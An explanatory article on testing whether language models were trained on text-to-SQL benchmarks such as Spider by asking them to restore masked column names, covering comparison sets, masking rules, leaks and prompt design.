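# Detecting benchmark contamination by asking language models to predict masked column names

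## What the test asks and what it is meant to reveal

Masked column-name prediction is a test for whether a language model was trained on a benchmark's databases. A tester hides some of a database's column names, asks the model to fill them in, and compares how well it does on the public benchmark and on databases that should not be in its training data. Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues proposed the test in *Investigating the Impact of Data Contamination of Large Language Models* (2024) for benchmarks in which a model turns questions into database queries. They ran it on GPT-3.5, an OpenAI model that newer ones have long since replaced.

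The two tables below are adapted from an example in *Semantic Evaluation for Text-to-SQL with Distilled Test Suites* (Zhong, Yu and Klein, 2020). A blank replaces one column name.

```sql
CREATE TABLE State (
  state       TEXT PRIMARY KEY,
  area        REAL
);

CREATE TABLE People (
  person_id   INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  name        TEXT,
  ________    INTEGER,
  born_state  TEXT,
  FOREIGN KEY (born_state) REFERENCES State(state)
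);
```

The model is instructed to return this text with the missing column name filled in. The correct name is `age`. Someone who had never seen the database could guess it, since the table lists people, the column holds whole numbers, and age is commonly recorded, but `birth_year`, `height` and `income` would also fit. A correct answer would be much harder to attribute to guessing if the missing name were `n_prev_addr`.

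### Tables, keys and dumps

A relational database stores data in tables, where each column holds one kind of fact and each row is one record. A primary key is a column whose value identifies exactly one row, as `person_id` does for people. A foreign key is a column whose values must occur in a column of another table. For example, every `born_state` in `People` must be listed in `State`. Foreign keys show how the tables are related. To find the area of the state where Alice was born, a query has to match `born_state` in `People` with `state` in `State`, an operation called a join.

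The schema is the names and structure of the tables and columns, without the data in them. A dump is a text file of commands in SQL, the standard database language, that rebuilds the whole database. CREATE TABLE commands, like the two above, set up the schema, and INSERT commands add the rows, for instance `INSERT INTO People VALUES (1, 'Alice', 34, 'CA')`. Because a dump is plain text, it can end up in a language model's training data as easily as a web page can. Ranaldi and colleagues removed the INSERT commands from their dumps before hiding any names, since visible values would help a model infer a column's name.

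### The task that the benchmark scores

Text-to-SQL is the task of turning a question in ordinary language into a SQL query. Take the question "Which people aged 34 or over have Alice in their name?" A correct answer, given the tables above, is:

```sql
SELECT name FROM People WHERE age >= 34 AND name LIKE '%Alice%'
```

A text-to-SQL benchmark is a collection of databases with many such questions, each paired with a human-written reference query. At test time, the model gets the schema (often the whole dump) and a question, and must write its own query.

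Marking that query is hard. Comparing its text with the reference can reject a correct query, because two different queries can mean the same thing. For whole numbers, `age > 33` and `age >= 34` select the same people. Running both queries on one database and comparing the results can accept a wrong query. If every Alice in the database is over 34, a query that omits the age condition still returns the right rows. No procedure can decide in general whether two SQL queries are equivalent, so Zhong and colleagues use an approximation. They generate many random databases and keep a small set that distinguishes the reference query from near misses, such as the same query with one condition dropped or `>=` changed to `>`. A model's query passes if its results match the reference query's on every database in that set. They used this method to check the marking scheme that was then official for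 Spider, the public benchmark that Ranaldi and colleagues later tested. The official scheme rejected correct queries at a rate of 2.5 percent on average and 8.1 percent in the worst case.

Ranaldi and colleagues graded GPT-3.5's SQL this way. The masked-name test has a separate score, DC-accuracy, which is the share of hidden names the model restores exactly. A model can do well on one measure and badly on the other.

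### Contamination is not memorisation

Researchers do not agree on what data contamination is, as *A Survey on Data Contamination for Large Language Models* (2025) notes. Ranaldi and colleagues define it broadly, to mean that a model may have trained on parts of the dataset later used to evaluate it. *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley, 2024) defines it more narrowly, as a leak that gives some signal of the correct answer to at least one test item. Under this definition, training on the test inputs alone generally does not count.

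In text-to-SQL, the model is given the schema as part of its input at test time. A model that saw a benchmark's schemas in training, but nothing else from the benchmark, is contaminated in the broad sense of having been exposed to material that later serves as a test, though probably not in the narrow sense. The masked-name test only makes sense as a contamination test if contamination is defined broadly.

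Memorisation is a matter of what a model can reproduce. *Scrub It Out!* (2025) defines it for a string $s$ by two conditions. There must be some preceding text $p$ after which $s$ is the model's most likely continuation, and $p$ followed by $s$ must occur in the training data:

$$s = \arg\max_{\hat{s}} f_\theta(\hat{s} \mid p) \quad \text{and} \quad [p \,\|\, s] \in \mathcal{D}$$

Here $f_\theta$ is the model's likelihood for a continuation and $\mathcal{D}$ is its training data. An outsider can check the first condition by prompting. The second is the thing an outsider wants to find out. (The masked-name task is also slightly easier than this definition requires, because the model sees the text on both sides of the gap.)

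Ranaldi and colleagues treat contamination and memorisation as near synonyms, but a model can be contaminated without being able to recite anything. Sela (2026), in *No Memorization, No Detection*, put ten copies of each of a set of maths test problems into the training data of small language models. Under the lightest training regime, which adjusted less than 0.2 percent of the model's parameters, the models picked up the format of the solutions but gave a different solution each time they were sampled. A detector that looks for repeated, near-identical outputs did no better than chance, but a method that reads the probabilities the model assigns to the text told leaked problems from clean ones 78 percent of the time on the largest model. These models had at most 410 million parameters, tiny by commercial standards, and larger models tend to memorise more. Still, failing to restore a benchmark's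 column names does not prove that a model never saw them.

A model can also recite a dataset's column names without any sign that it can recite the data under them. In *Elephants Never Forget*, Bordt, Nori and Caruana (2024) tested GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on ten tabular datasets, including a set of credit records from the company FICO that people can download only after accepting a usage agreement. Both models could name its columns, but neither could continue its rows in any of four tests designed to bring out memorised data. Papers and documentation often list a dataset's columns, so a model may pick up the names from text about the data.

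Memorising test answers may not improve a model's test score. In *Data Contamination*, Magar and Schwartz (2022) planted labelled test items in the training data of BERT, an early language model, and measured separately how well it recalled the labels and how much its test score improved. In one run, the model was 15 points better at recalling labels for planted items than for unplanted ones, but its test score improved by less than one point.

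### Four things a model may have seen

"The model has seen the benchmark" can therefore mean several things, which call for different tests.

| Material | In the example | What it could give the model at test time | Does hiding column names probe it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schema | `People`, `age`, the link to `State` | Familiarity with the tables and how they join | Yes |
| Rows | Alice, 34, CA | Typical values and their spelling | No |
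| Questions | "Which people aged 34 or over…?" | Familiar wording | No |
| Reference SQL | `SELECT name FROM People…` | The answer itself | No |

The last row describes the most damaging case. *NLP Evaluation in trouble* (2023) distinguishes exposure to a benchmark's raw text from exposure to its annotations, the answers people added, and holds that leaked test annotations completely invalidate the experiment. *DCR* (2025) draws a similar distinction between test inputs seen with and without their answers.

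A model could have learned some of Spider's schemas from a tutorial that predates the benchmark, without ever seeing a Spider question. Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2018), in *Spider*, took about 70 of its 200 databases from college courses, SQL tutorials, textbook examples and files they found online. About 40 more came from a website that published only schemas, which the team filled with generated rows. They assembled the remaining 90 from existing tables of Wikipedia data. Students wrote the questions and the SQL afterwards. The original schemas would not always match Spider's exactly, because the team edited some by hand and spelled out abbreviated column names.

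Reference queries also contain column names, so a model that trained on the query above has learned that `People` has a column called `age`, even if it never saw the dump. The masked-name test therefore measures knowledge of the schema, however the model acquired it.

A column-name test cannot show whether a model has seen a benchmark's questions. To test for that, Safarzadeh, Patel and colleagues (2026), in *SPENCE*, left the schemas unchanged and reworded the questions in ten steps of increasing distance from the original. On Spider, all six models they tested lost more than 10 points of accuracy on the most distant rewordings. On BIRD, released almost five years later, accuracy hardly changed. They interpret the contrast as a sign that the models had been exposed to Spider's questions.

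### Why the test is so indirect

The direct way to find out whether a model trained on a benchmark is to search its training data, but nobody outside the company can do this for commercial models. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman et al., 2025) scored 13 developers on what they disclose and found that none adequately reports how much its training data overlaps with the tests it runs.

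New laws have done little to change this. California and the European Union both require summaries of training data (Orr, *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, 2026), and enforcement of the EU rule began on 2 August 2026. By that week, the AI Accountability Lab, a research group in Dublin, had found 39 public summaries. According to its report, *Enforcement day is here! 39 public summaries assessed, 20 still missing* (2026), no developer had listed the specific websites it crawled, and most cited Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages, without giving the version. Summaries this general cannot show whether a particular set of SQL files was in the training data.

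The next best option would be to examine the probabilities a model assigns to each token (a word or piece of a word), since text from the training data tends to get higher ones. Most contamination detectors work this way. But Lau, Pawlicki and colleagues (2026) note in *Uncovering the Tells* that the interfaces to leading commercial models expose little or none of this information. Tests of those models therefore have to rely on the text they write.

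Asking a model directly does not reliably show whether it has seen a dataset. When Bordt and colleagues asked GPT-4 in an ordinary chat for the column names of the FICO dataset, it replied that it did not know them because it had never seen the data. It produced them when the prompt included worked examples from other datasets. Tests that rely on text output therefore tend to combine two parts. *Detecting Data Contamination in Large Language Models* (2026) describes these as a hook in the prompt that guides the model and a change to the data that shows whether the model has memorised it. In the masked-name test, the hook is the instruction to complete the dump, and the change is the masking of the column names.

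### From restored names to prior exposure

Ranaldi and colleagues argue that if a model restores masked column names in databases it may have seen but fails on new ones, contamination has occurred. This argument has five steps, and each depends on a separate assumption.

1. The model restores some share of the hidden names on the public benchmark. GPT-3.5 averaged 33 percent on Spider. *This assumes that an exact match is a fair measure of knowing a name, although `years` in place of `age` earns nothing.*
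2. It restores a smaller share on the comparison set. GPT-3.5 averaged 13 percent on Termite, which Ranaldi and colleagues built for the purpose. *This assumes that the model never saw the comparison databases, so that whatever it gets right there is guesswork.*
3. The same guesswork would have earned about the same share on the public benchmark. *This assumes that the names in the two sets are equally predictable.*
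4. The surplus on the public benchmark comes from something the model retained from training. *This assumes that no other difference between the sets produces it, and that it is not an accident of which databases each set happens to contain.*
5. What the model retained, it got from the benchmark. *This assumes that the same schemas were not available to it from a textbook, a tutorial or some other source.*

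Much of this comes down to a subtraction. Let $r$ be the share of names restored and $g$ the share a model could restore by guessing, and let $m$ be the share it restores only because it has seen them. Then $r_{\text{public}} = g_{\text{public}} + m$ and $r_{\text{unseen}} = g_{\text{unseen}}$, so

$$r_{\text{public}} - r_{\text{unseen}} = m + (g_{\text{public}} - g_{\text{unseen}}).$$

The 20-point gap for GPT-3.5 equals $m$ only if the last bracket is zero. If Spider's names were 10 points easier to guess than Termite's, half of the gap would not come from memory. Ranaldi and colleagues accept that a model can deduce column names from the table name and the other columns, which is why they need a comparison set.

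None of the five steps involves a question or a SQL query. Inferring an inflated benchmark score from a familiar schema requires a further argument, either that knowing the schema in advance helps a model write correct queries or that a model that has seen the schema has probably seen the answers too.

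## Choosing the suspected benchmark and an unseen comparison set

GPT-3.5's score of 33 percent on Spider doesn't show contamination by itself, because guessing could account for all 33 points or only 5. The score on a comparison set estimates how many points come from guessing, provided that the model hasn't seen the set's databases and their column names are about as easy to guess as Spider's. Both conditions are hard to meet at once, because the databases most like a public benchmark are other public databases, which the model may also have seen.

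If the model has seen part of the comparison set, its score there is too high. This shrinks the gap between its scores on the benchmark and the comparison set, so the tester may miss real contamination. The gap grows if the comparison set's column names are harder to guess than the benchmark's, and the tester may then report contamination that never happened.

### Where Spider's schemas came from

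Spider is an obvious benchmark to suspect because it has been public since 2018 and Ranaldi and colleagues call it the de facto standard for text-to-SQL. It has 10,181 questions on 200 databases from 138 subject areas. Ranaldi and colleagues used only the validation set, which has 1,035 questions on 20 databases, because they gave GPT-3.5 no worked examples and so didn't need the training set.

Yu and colleagues split Spider so that no database occurs in both the training and test parts, in order to test systems trained on Spider on schemas that are new to them. The split doesn't ensure that the schemas are new to a model trained on large amounts of web text, because that text may include every part of Spider.

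Such a model may also know Spider's column names from somewhere else. Yu and colleagues drew on three kinds of source, and each gives a model a way to score well without having seen Spider.

About 70 databases came from courses, tutorials and similar sources. A sample database from a tutorial can also appear in other tutorials that borrow it and in solutions that students post, so a model has several chances to learn it.

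Another 40 or so came from DatabaseAnswers, a website with more than 1,000 database designs. A model's training data may include the designs that Spider uses. It may also include many others from the same site, and learning their naming conventions would help the model predict names in a design it wasn't trained on.

The Wikipedia tables behind the remaining 90 came from WikiSQL, an earlier text-to-SQL dataset whose questions each concern a single table. Yu and colleagues selected about 500 of these tables and joined related ones into databases. Many of the column names therefore began as headings in Wikipedia articles, and a model could have seen them there or in WikiSQL. Spider mainly added foreign keys and some extra tables that connect two others. Names in a connecting table are among the easiest to guess. For example, a table that records which singer performs in which concert will almost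 certainly have a singer ID and a concert ID. Correct guesses of names that could only have come from Spider are therefore often the weakest evidence that a model has seen the benchmark.

Because the team usually spelled out abbreviations, names were also easier to restore exactly. `student_id` has one obvious spelling, whereas its abbreviation could be `stu_id`, `stud_id`, `sid` or `StuID`. Some abbreviations remained, however. Ranaldi and colleagues found that abbreviations make up 10 percent of the names in the validation databases on average, 36 percent in `pets_1` and 41 percent in `real_estate_properties`.

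Yu and colleagues do not say which database came from which source, but a few in the validation part are recognisable from their tables. `world_1` has the same three main tables (cities, countries and the languages spoken in them) as `world`, a practice database distributed with the database system MySQL. `network_1`, about high-school students who befriend and like one another, closely resembles an exercise from Stanford's online database course. `voter_1`, which contains contestants, area codes and telephone votes, resembles `voter`, a demonstration program for the database system VoltDB. No document confirms that the three databases came from these sources.

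These resemblances matter because `network_1` and `voter_1` are the only two databases in which GPT-3.5 restored every hidden name. (Ranaldi and colleagues list no score for `world_1`.) If the resemblances are real, the two best results came from schemas that were on the web for years before Spider.

In such a case, the edits can help identify the source. The friendship table in the Stanford exercise has columns `ID1` and `ID2`, while the one in `network_1` has `student_id` and `friend_id`. A model that answers `ID2` is probably recalling the exercise, but one that answers `friend_id` may be recalling Spider or making a sensible guess.

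### How Termite was made

Ranaldi and colleagues considered existing datasets unsuitable for comparison. Even a dataset released after a model's training may consist of older material from Wikipedia or from Kaggle, a site where people share datasets. They note that hidden test sets can have the same problem. So they made their own dataset, Termite ("Text-to-SQL Repository Made Invisible to Engines").

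Termite has ten handmade databases on different subjects and 202 questions, about five per database at each of Spider's four difficulty levels. Anyone can download it, but the files are encrypted so that search engines and web crawlers cannot read them. The password is in the paper, next to the link. This guards against accidental inclusion in training data, which is what Ranaldi and colleagues set out to prevent, but someone could still unlock the files and post a readable copy.

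There is a small chance that GPT-3.5's training data included some of these databases or similar ones. *Termite Italian Text-to-SQL*, another paper from the group (Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues, December 2024), explains that part of the dataset was thoroughly reworked from databases designed by students at the University of Rome Tor Vergata. Students sometimes post their coursework, and coursework tends to follow textbook examples.

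In a 2023 experiment reported in *Prompting LLMs in Italian language for Text-to-SQL translation*, Ranaldi, Ruzzetti and colleagues sent GPT-3.5 the dumps of three databases they described as "definitely unseen". These covered drugs and prescriptions, a sports centre, and Covid and hospitals. Termite includes databases called `farma`, `centri` ("centres") and `coronavirus`. The papers do not connect the two sets, and the 2023 databases had 16 to 20 tables each against an average of four in Termite, so any versions of them in Termite would have to be much smaller. Even if the sets are related, the overlap would matter only if OpenAI had trained the later model on what the group sent.

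Neither possibility undermines the main result. Any exposure to Termite would have raised GPT-3.5's score on it and made the gap with Spider smaller than it should be. A difference in how easy the names are to guess could have made the gap larger.

### How closely the two sets match

Ranaldi and colleagues built Termite to resemble Spider's validation part and published these figures for the two:

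| | Spider (validation) | Termite |
|---|---|---|
| Databases | 20 | 10 |
| Tables per database | 4.2 | 4.0 |
| Columns per table | 5.46 | 5.56 |
| Foreign keys per column | 0.16 | 0.13 |
| Share of compound names | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Share of abbreviated names | 0.10 | 0.12 |
| Questions | 1,035 | 202 |

The sizes match well, which is useful for the masked-name test because the number of visible columns affects how much context a model has for predicting the masked name. The test does not depend on the number of questions.

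The largest difference in naming is in compound names, which are made of several words, such as `birth_date`. This difference could make masked names either harder or easier to predict. Compound names are harder to restore exactly because the same idea can be written in several ways (`birth_date`, `date_of_birth`, `dob`). But in a table that already shows `template_type_description`, a hidden `template_type_code` is easier to guess than most single words.

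Individual databases also vary widely around these averages. In Spider, the share of compound names ranges from 30 percent in `car_1` to 100 percent in `cre_Doc_Template_Mgt`. In Termite, it ranges from 20 to 65 percent, and seven of the 20 Spider databases exceed 65 percent. Half of Termite's databases have no abbreviations, but abbreviations make up 43 percent of the names in `voli` ("flights").

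Abbreviations can make a hidden column name harder to predict, because the name is hard to spell exactly and the visible names reveal less about their neighbours. In the 2023 experiment, Ranaldi and colleagues removed the vowels from all table and column names and asked GPT-3.5 for SQL queries as before. On the twelve questions that required joining more than two tables, its correct answers fell from seven to none. The drop suggests that GPT-3.5 depended heavily on readable names, though twelve questions is a very small sample. The task was writing SQL, but guessing a hidden name from its neighbours relies on the same clues.

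### What the human check established

Simple counts cannot show whether one set of questions is harder than another, so Ranaldi and colleagues also ran a test with ten people who knew SQL well. Six were master's students in computer science and four were graduates. Each answered 40 questions, 20 drawn at random from each dataset, over two sessions. For each question, they saw a diagram of the database and a question in ordinary language, and had to choose the correct SQL query from three options. One wrong option was an altered copy of the correct query, and the other was the query from the same dataset with the most similar wording.

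On average, the annotators chose correctly 91 percent of the time on Spider and 94 percent on Termite. They also largely agreed with one another, with a Fleiss's kappa of 0.79 for Spider and 0.85 for Termite (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement). Ranaldi and colleagues conclude that the two datasets are equally hard to translate into SQL.

The check is weak even for that purpose. When people get more than nine in ten right on both sets, a difference in difficulty is hard to detect. Recognising a correct query among three is also much easier than writing one.

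The larger problem for the masked-name test is that the annotators could see the whole schema, so they never had to guess a column name. Two databases can be equally easy to query even if one has names like `age` and `country` and the other has names that nobody would predict. The obvious check would have been to give the same ten people schemas from both datasets with some column names masked, and count how many they restored. This check would have to exclude annotators who had worked with Spider before. A model with searchable training data could replace the human annotators, provided that a search found neither dataset in it. The difference between its scores on Spider and Termite would then be an estimate of how much easier Spider's names are to guess.

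### Whether Termite's column names were Italian

Seven of Termite's ten databases have Italian names, among them `farmacia` ("pharmacy"), `recensioni` ("reviews") and `galleria` ("gallery"). If the column names were Italian too, GPT-3.5 had to predict English names on Spider and Italian ones on Termite.

The best evidence comes from *Termite Italian Text-to-SQL*, which presents the dataset as a benchmark for Italian and describes the databases as originally made in Italian. The dataset has the same ten databases, 202 questions and averages as in the table above. The bowling database, for example, includes the tables `pista` ("lane"), `giocatori` ("players") and `partita` ("game"), and columns such as `ora_inizio` ("start time") and `id_pista` ("lane ID").

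GPT-3.5 was therefore probably guessing Italian names, but the published papers do not confirm this. In the earlier paper, which reports the masked-name test, Ranaldi and colleagues neither state the language of the column names nor mention a translation. They write that Termite resembles Spider in "the lexicon used in the schema definition", which might suggest English, but the same sentence appears in the later paper about databases whose names are visibly Italian, so it does not show which language the test used.

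The language could account for a large part of the result. If `ora_inizio` were hidden, a model could infer from the neighbouring columns that the name is in Italian, but it would still have to choose between `ora_inizio`, `ora_di_inizio`, `orario_inizio` and plain `inizio`. In English, `start_time` is close to a standard name. GPT-3.5 was also probably trained on far more English schemas than Italian ones. If Italian lowered its guess rate, that part of the 20-point gap is not due to memory of Spider.

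The matching figures don't account for language, because an Italian schema can have exactly as many compounds and abbreviations as an English one and still be much harder to guess. Translating Termite's schemas into English and repeating the test on the same version of GPT-3.5 would show how much the language affected the score. Until someone does that, the 13 percent on Termite is a doubtful estimate of what GPT-3.5 could have guessed on Spider without having seen it.

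### Other places to find a comparison set

Instead of relying on Termite, a tester can collect databases created after the model's training cutoff, the date when its training data ends. These are plentiful, so the comparison isn't limited to ten databases, and they can be in English and on any subject.

A new file may contain an old schema. For example, a programmer who sets up an online shop this month may copy the tables from a ten-year-old template. BIRD carries a similar risk as a comparison set. Ranaldi and colleagues name it as an example of a dataset built from public sources such as Kaggle, so a model could have learned its column names well without having seen any of its questions. The rewording test of Safarzadeh and colleagues gave signs of contamination on Spider and on SParC and CoSQL, two benchmarks of multi-turn questions that reuse Spider's databases, but not on BIRD. That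 test concerns only the questions, so it doesn't rule out that a model has learned BIRD's column names.

Recent schemas may also contain the names that a language model would choose, because programmers now write much of their code with language models. The model under test would then guess unusually well on the comparison set, and the gap between the two sets would be too small. The next model will have a later cutoff and may have been trained on these schemas, so testers need a fresh set for each model. This makes it hard to compare results across models.

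Private company databases avoid the problem of public copies, at least when the company designed the schema itself rather than buying it with a software package. *Text-to-SQL Evaluation Toolkit* (Hassanzadeh, Perlitz and colleagues, 2026) offers some precedent for pairing them with public data, since it compares text-to-SQL systems on both established public benchmarks and new enterprise ones. Company schemas are risky for a masked-name test, however, because they often contain abbreviations that only the staff understand. A model would guess few of them, and almost any public benchmark would look contaminated by comparison. Outsiders usually cannot check the result, because the company will not publish its schemas. Such a set can remain unseen for years if the company keeps it private, but testing a commercial model means sending the schemas to the model's developer, so the tester needs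 an assurance that the developer will not train on them.

The closest match would be a set of new schemas on the benchmark's own subjects. For each Spider database, someone who has never seen it would write a schema from a short description, such as a kennel with dogs, owners and treatments, and a target number of tables and columns. Several people should share the work so that one person's habits do not shape the whole set, and none of them should use a language model. This takes far less effort than building a benchmark, because the masked-name test needs only schemas. Spider took 11 students about 1,000 hours, but that included writing and reviewing thousands of questions and queries.

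One weakness of this method is that the column names the writers choose may still be more or less predictable than Spider's, which come from many sources and have been edited. Once the set is published, models may also be trained on it. Withholding some of the schemas helps, and encryption helps for a while. Termite has been available since 2024 and its password has been published, so current models may have been trained on it.

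### Properties to match

A comparison set from any source should resemble the benchmark in everything that affects how easily a model can guess the masked column names. Each row of this checklist gives a property, why it matters and how to check it.

| Property | Why it matters | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Language of the names | Models guess better in languages they have read more of | Read the schemas, and translate one set if they differ |
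| Predictability | Any difference goes straight into the gap | Ask people who know neither set to fill in hidden names from both |
| Abbreviations and compounds | They change how many spellings are plausible | Count them per database, and compare the spread as well as the average |
| Subjects | Common subjects have more or less standard names | Pair each benchmark database with one on the same subject |
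| Size | More visible columns give more clues | Compare tables per database and columns per table |
| Foreign keys | A linked column often repeats the hidden name | Compare foreign keys per column |
| Authorship | Schemas by one person or site share naming habits | Record who wrote each schema, and use several writers |
| Format of the dump | Data types, comments and capital letters all give hints | Export both sets with the same tool and settings |

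## Masking columns, prompting the model and scoring its answers

Once a tester has the two sets of databases, a short script can run the test. Ranaldi and colleagues describe five steps:

1. Take the dump of each database.
2. Delete the INSERT commands, so that only the schema remains.
3. In each table, replace 25 percent of the column names with a mask, a placeholder for a missing word.
4. Ask the model to return the dump with suitable column names in place of the masks.
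5. Compare its names with the originals and work out the share it restored exactly.

The paper leaves out several details that can change the score. It does not give the wording of the prompt or the temperature (a setting for how random the model's output is). It also omits how the team picked the columns, rounded 25 percent in small tables and treated foreign-key lines that repeat a masked name. Two other missing details are how many times they ran the test on each database and whether `Age` counts as a match for `age`. Anyone who repeats the test has to settle these points, preferably before seeing any answers, and apply the same rules to both sets.

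### A masked schema

The dump below describes an invented bicycle workshop with 20 columns in four tables. Numbered blanks replace six of the names.

```sql
CREATE TABLE customer (
  customer_id   INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  first_name    TEXT,
  last_name     TEXT,
  __1__         TEXT,
  joined_on     DATE
);

CREATE TABLE mechanic (
  __2__         INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  name          TEXT
);

CREATE TABLE bike (
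  bike_id       INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  __3__         INTEGER,
  brand         TEXT,
  __4__         TEXT,
  colour        TEXT,
  wheel_size    INTEGER,
  FOREIGN KEY (__3__) REFERENCES customer(customer_id)
);

CREATE TABLE repair (
  repair_id     INTEGER PRIMARY KEY,
  bike_id       INTEGER,
  mechanic_id   INTEGER,
  __5__         DATE,
  pickup_date   DATE,
  price         REAL,
  __6__         REAL,
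  FOREIGN KEY (bike_id) REFERENCES bike(bike_id),
  FOREIGN KEY (mechanic_id) REFERENCES mechanic(__2__)
);
```

The missing names, in order, are `phone`, `mechanic_id`, `customer_id`, `frame_no`, `dropoff_date` and `wobble_mm`. Most programmers would guess `mechanic_id`, but hardly anyone would guess `wobble_mm`, which records how far a wheel rim is out of true.

### How many columns to mask

A quarter of a table's columns is rarely a whole number. The `mechanic` table has two columns, so 25 percent is half a column. Silvestri, Veglianti and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models Know the Table*, give a rule that works here too, although their test hides the values in a row and leaves the column names visible. For a table with $p$ columns that may be masked and a coverage of $c$ (here 0.25), the number to mask is

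$$m = \max(1, \min(p, \lfloor p \cdot c + 0.5 \rfloor)).$$

This rounds to the nearest whole number, with halves going up, and always masks at least one column. Other rules give quite different totals:

| Columns in the table | Round down | Nearest, at least one | Round up |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (`mechanic`) | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 5 (`customer`) | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 6 (`bike`) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| 7 (`repair`) | 1 | 2 | 2 |
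| Whole workshop | 3 | 6 | 7 |

A programmer can pick a rounding rule without noticing. Python's built-in `round` function turns 0.5 into 0, because it rounds halves to the nearest even number, so a script that uses it skips every two-column table. Many of those are connecting tables, whose column names are easy to guess, so skipping them would probably lower the score.

Rounding matters most in small databases, and GPT-3.5's two perfect scores came from small ones. The tables in `network_1` have three, two and two columns, and those in `voter_1` have two, two and five. If Ranaldi and colleagues masked each database once, GPT-3.5 had to restore at most three names in `network_1` and at most four in `voter_1` to score 100 percent.

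The share of columns masked also affects how hard the task is. When Silvestri and colleagues raised the coverage in their completion task from 20 to 50 percent, most of the verdicts that changed went from contaminated to not contaminated. Masking more columns removes clues the model could use to guess, but also removes original text that could trigger recall.

### Which columns to mask, and whether to mask them together

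Random selection is the simplest choice, and it makes the score an estimate for all the names in the schema. A tester can also select columns by a rule. Silvestri and colleagues preferred columns with varied values, since a model can often get a yes-or-no column right by luck. The equivalent for names is to prefer those that are hard to guess, but the score then applies only to such names. The tester also needs to use the same rule for both sets.

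Ranaldi and colleagues evidently masked all the chosen columns of a database together, since they asked the model to return the whole dump. The alternative is to mask one name per prompt, as Chang, Soni and colleagues (2023) did in *Speak, Memory* to find out which novels GPT-4 had memorised. They took passages of 40 to 60 tokens that contained one character's name and no other names, hid that name and asked the model for it. One member of the team tried the task using only the passage and got none right, so a correct answer was strong evidence of memorisation.

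Masking column names one at a time leaves every other name in the schema visible, which makes guessing easier than in the published procedure. It would also take 20 prompts to cover the workshop instead of one. Masking the names together avoids this, but a model may then give the right names in the wrong order. If the script hides `first_name` and `last_name` and the model returns them the other way round, it scores zero for both.

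### Names that leak from the rest of the dump

A dump often contains the same column name several times. If the script had masked `customer_id` only where the `bike` table defines it, the foreign-key line underneath would still have revealed the answer. Masking the name there too, as in the example, helps only a little, because the line also contains the name of the column it refers to, also `customer_id`. Similarly, `mechanic_id` is missing from the `mechanic` table but visible in `repair`.

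Other parts of a dump besides foreign keys can leak column names. Some export tools write the column names into every INSERT command, so deleting those commands removes names as well as values. Indexes, comments and rules such as `CHECK (wobble_mm >= 0)` can also repeat a name. Before sending a masked dump, the script should search it for each hidden name.

Ranaldi and colleagues mention deleting only the INSERT commands for this test, so leaks may have raised their scores, perhaps a little more on Spider, which has slightly more foreign keys per column than Termite. They removed foreign keys in a separate experiment on SQL accuracy. Both databases with perfect scores contain repeated names. In `voter_1`, `state` and `contestant_number` each occur in two tables, accounting for four of its nine columns. In `network_1`, the tables for friendships and likes both have a `student_id`.

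One remedy is to treat linked columns with the same name as a single item, mask all of them together and count the answer once. Another is to leave the links in place and report a separate score for masked names that are visible elsewhere. Deleting the foreign-key lines is not enough, because the matching column in the other table stays visible.

### Whether to name the benchmark

The prompt can name the benchmark or leave the model to recognise the schema. Golchin and Surdeanu (2023), in *Time Travel in LLMs*, compared the two approaches on text datasets. In their "guided instruction", they gave the model the dataset's name, the split an item came from and the beginning of the item, and asked it to finish the item exactly as in the dataset. In their "general instruction", they asked for a completion without naming the source.

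One item in WNLI, a dataset of sentence pairs, starts with a sentence about a dog that chases a cat up a tree. GPT-4 returned the second sentence, "The cat waited at the top," word for word when given the guided instruction, which names the dataset. It wrote a longer, different sentence when given the general instruction, which leaves out the name. Over ten items from the same part of WNLI, the average overlap with the original text, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.63 with the guided instruction and 0.36 with the general one. For film reviews from the test part of IMDB, the average was 0.16 with both instructions.

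Golchin and Surdeanu attribute such gains to contamination, arguing that the two instructions differ only in whether they name the dataset and its part. But the guided instruction also requires an exact match with the original, while the general one requires only a sentence that fits, and this may explain some of the gains.

A column-name test can avoid this problem by sending the same prompt twice, once with the words "from the Spider dataset" and once without. The masked names are identical in both runs, so easier names cannot explain a higher score when the benchmark is named, as they could when comparing Spider with Termite. The higher score could still come from general knowledge about Spider, such as that its makers usually spelled out abbreviations. The main comparison between the two datasets is safer with neither named, because a model cannot use a dataset's name to recall data it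 has never seen. The tester should also remove comments in the dump that identify the source.

### Other wording in the prompt

Chang and colleagues began their prompt by stating that the model had seen the passage in its training data, which should be false for a comparison set. *OWL* (2025), which applied the same kind of test to books in several languages, began by stating only that the passage came from a book. This neutral wording suits a test that has to treat two sets alike.

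Both prompts required the model to guess even if it was uncertain. Without that instruction, a cautious model may leave blanks it could have filled, and the score then partly measures its caution.

Bordt and colleagues use worked examples from other datasets to show the model what to do without revealing anything about the dataset under test. They call this zero-knowledge prompting. They also instructed chat models to act as "an autocomplete bot for tabular datasets" for the same purpose. A masked-name prompt could include one masked schema and its solution, taken from neither set. The example should be the same for every database, because a model may copy the example's naming style.

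The tester also has to choose the form of the model's answer. Asking for the complete dump, as Ranaldi and colleagues did, keeps the task close to reproducing a training text. A numbered list of names is easier for a script to read. Silvestri and colleagues let models reason first, then give the final answer between fixed tags. Many current models reason before they answer anyway, which could help them work out names they have never seen. A tester should therefore use the same reasoning setting for both sets and report it.

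### Temperature and repeated draws

Zero is the natural choice of temperature for the masked-name test, because the model then picks the most probable next token at each step and its answers hardly vary. Golchin and Surdeanu used zero, and so did Silvestri and colleagues, who found that raising it to 0.6 changed few of their verdicts. Ranaldi and colleagues ran GPT-3.5 at a temperature of 1 in their later work on Termite as an Italian benchmark, but they were using it to write SQL. If a model's interface does not offer the setting, the tester can send each prompt several times and average the scores.

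The random choice of columns also affects the score. There are 3,150 ways to mask one column in `customer`, one in `mechanic`, two in `bike` and two in `repair`, and some are much easier than others. A single draw has only a 2 in 7 chance of masking `wobble_mm`. With ten draws, the chance of never masking it falls to about 3 percent. A tester should therefore draw the masks many times, record the random seeds so that others can reproduce the draws, and average the results for each database.

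Each draw needs a new conversation. Most of the names hidden in one draw are visible in earlier draws, so a model with those prompts in its context can copy the answers.

### Malformed answers, refusals and lookups

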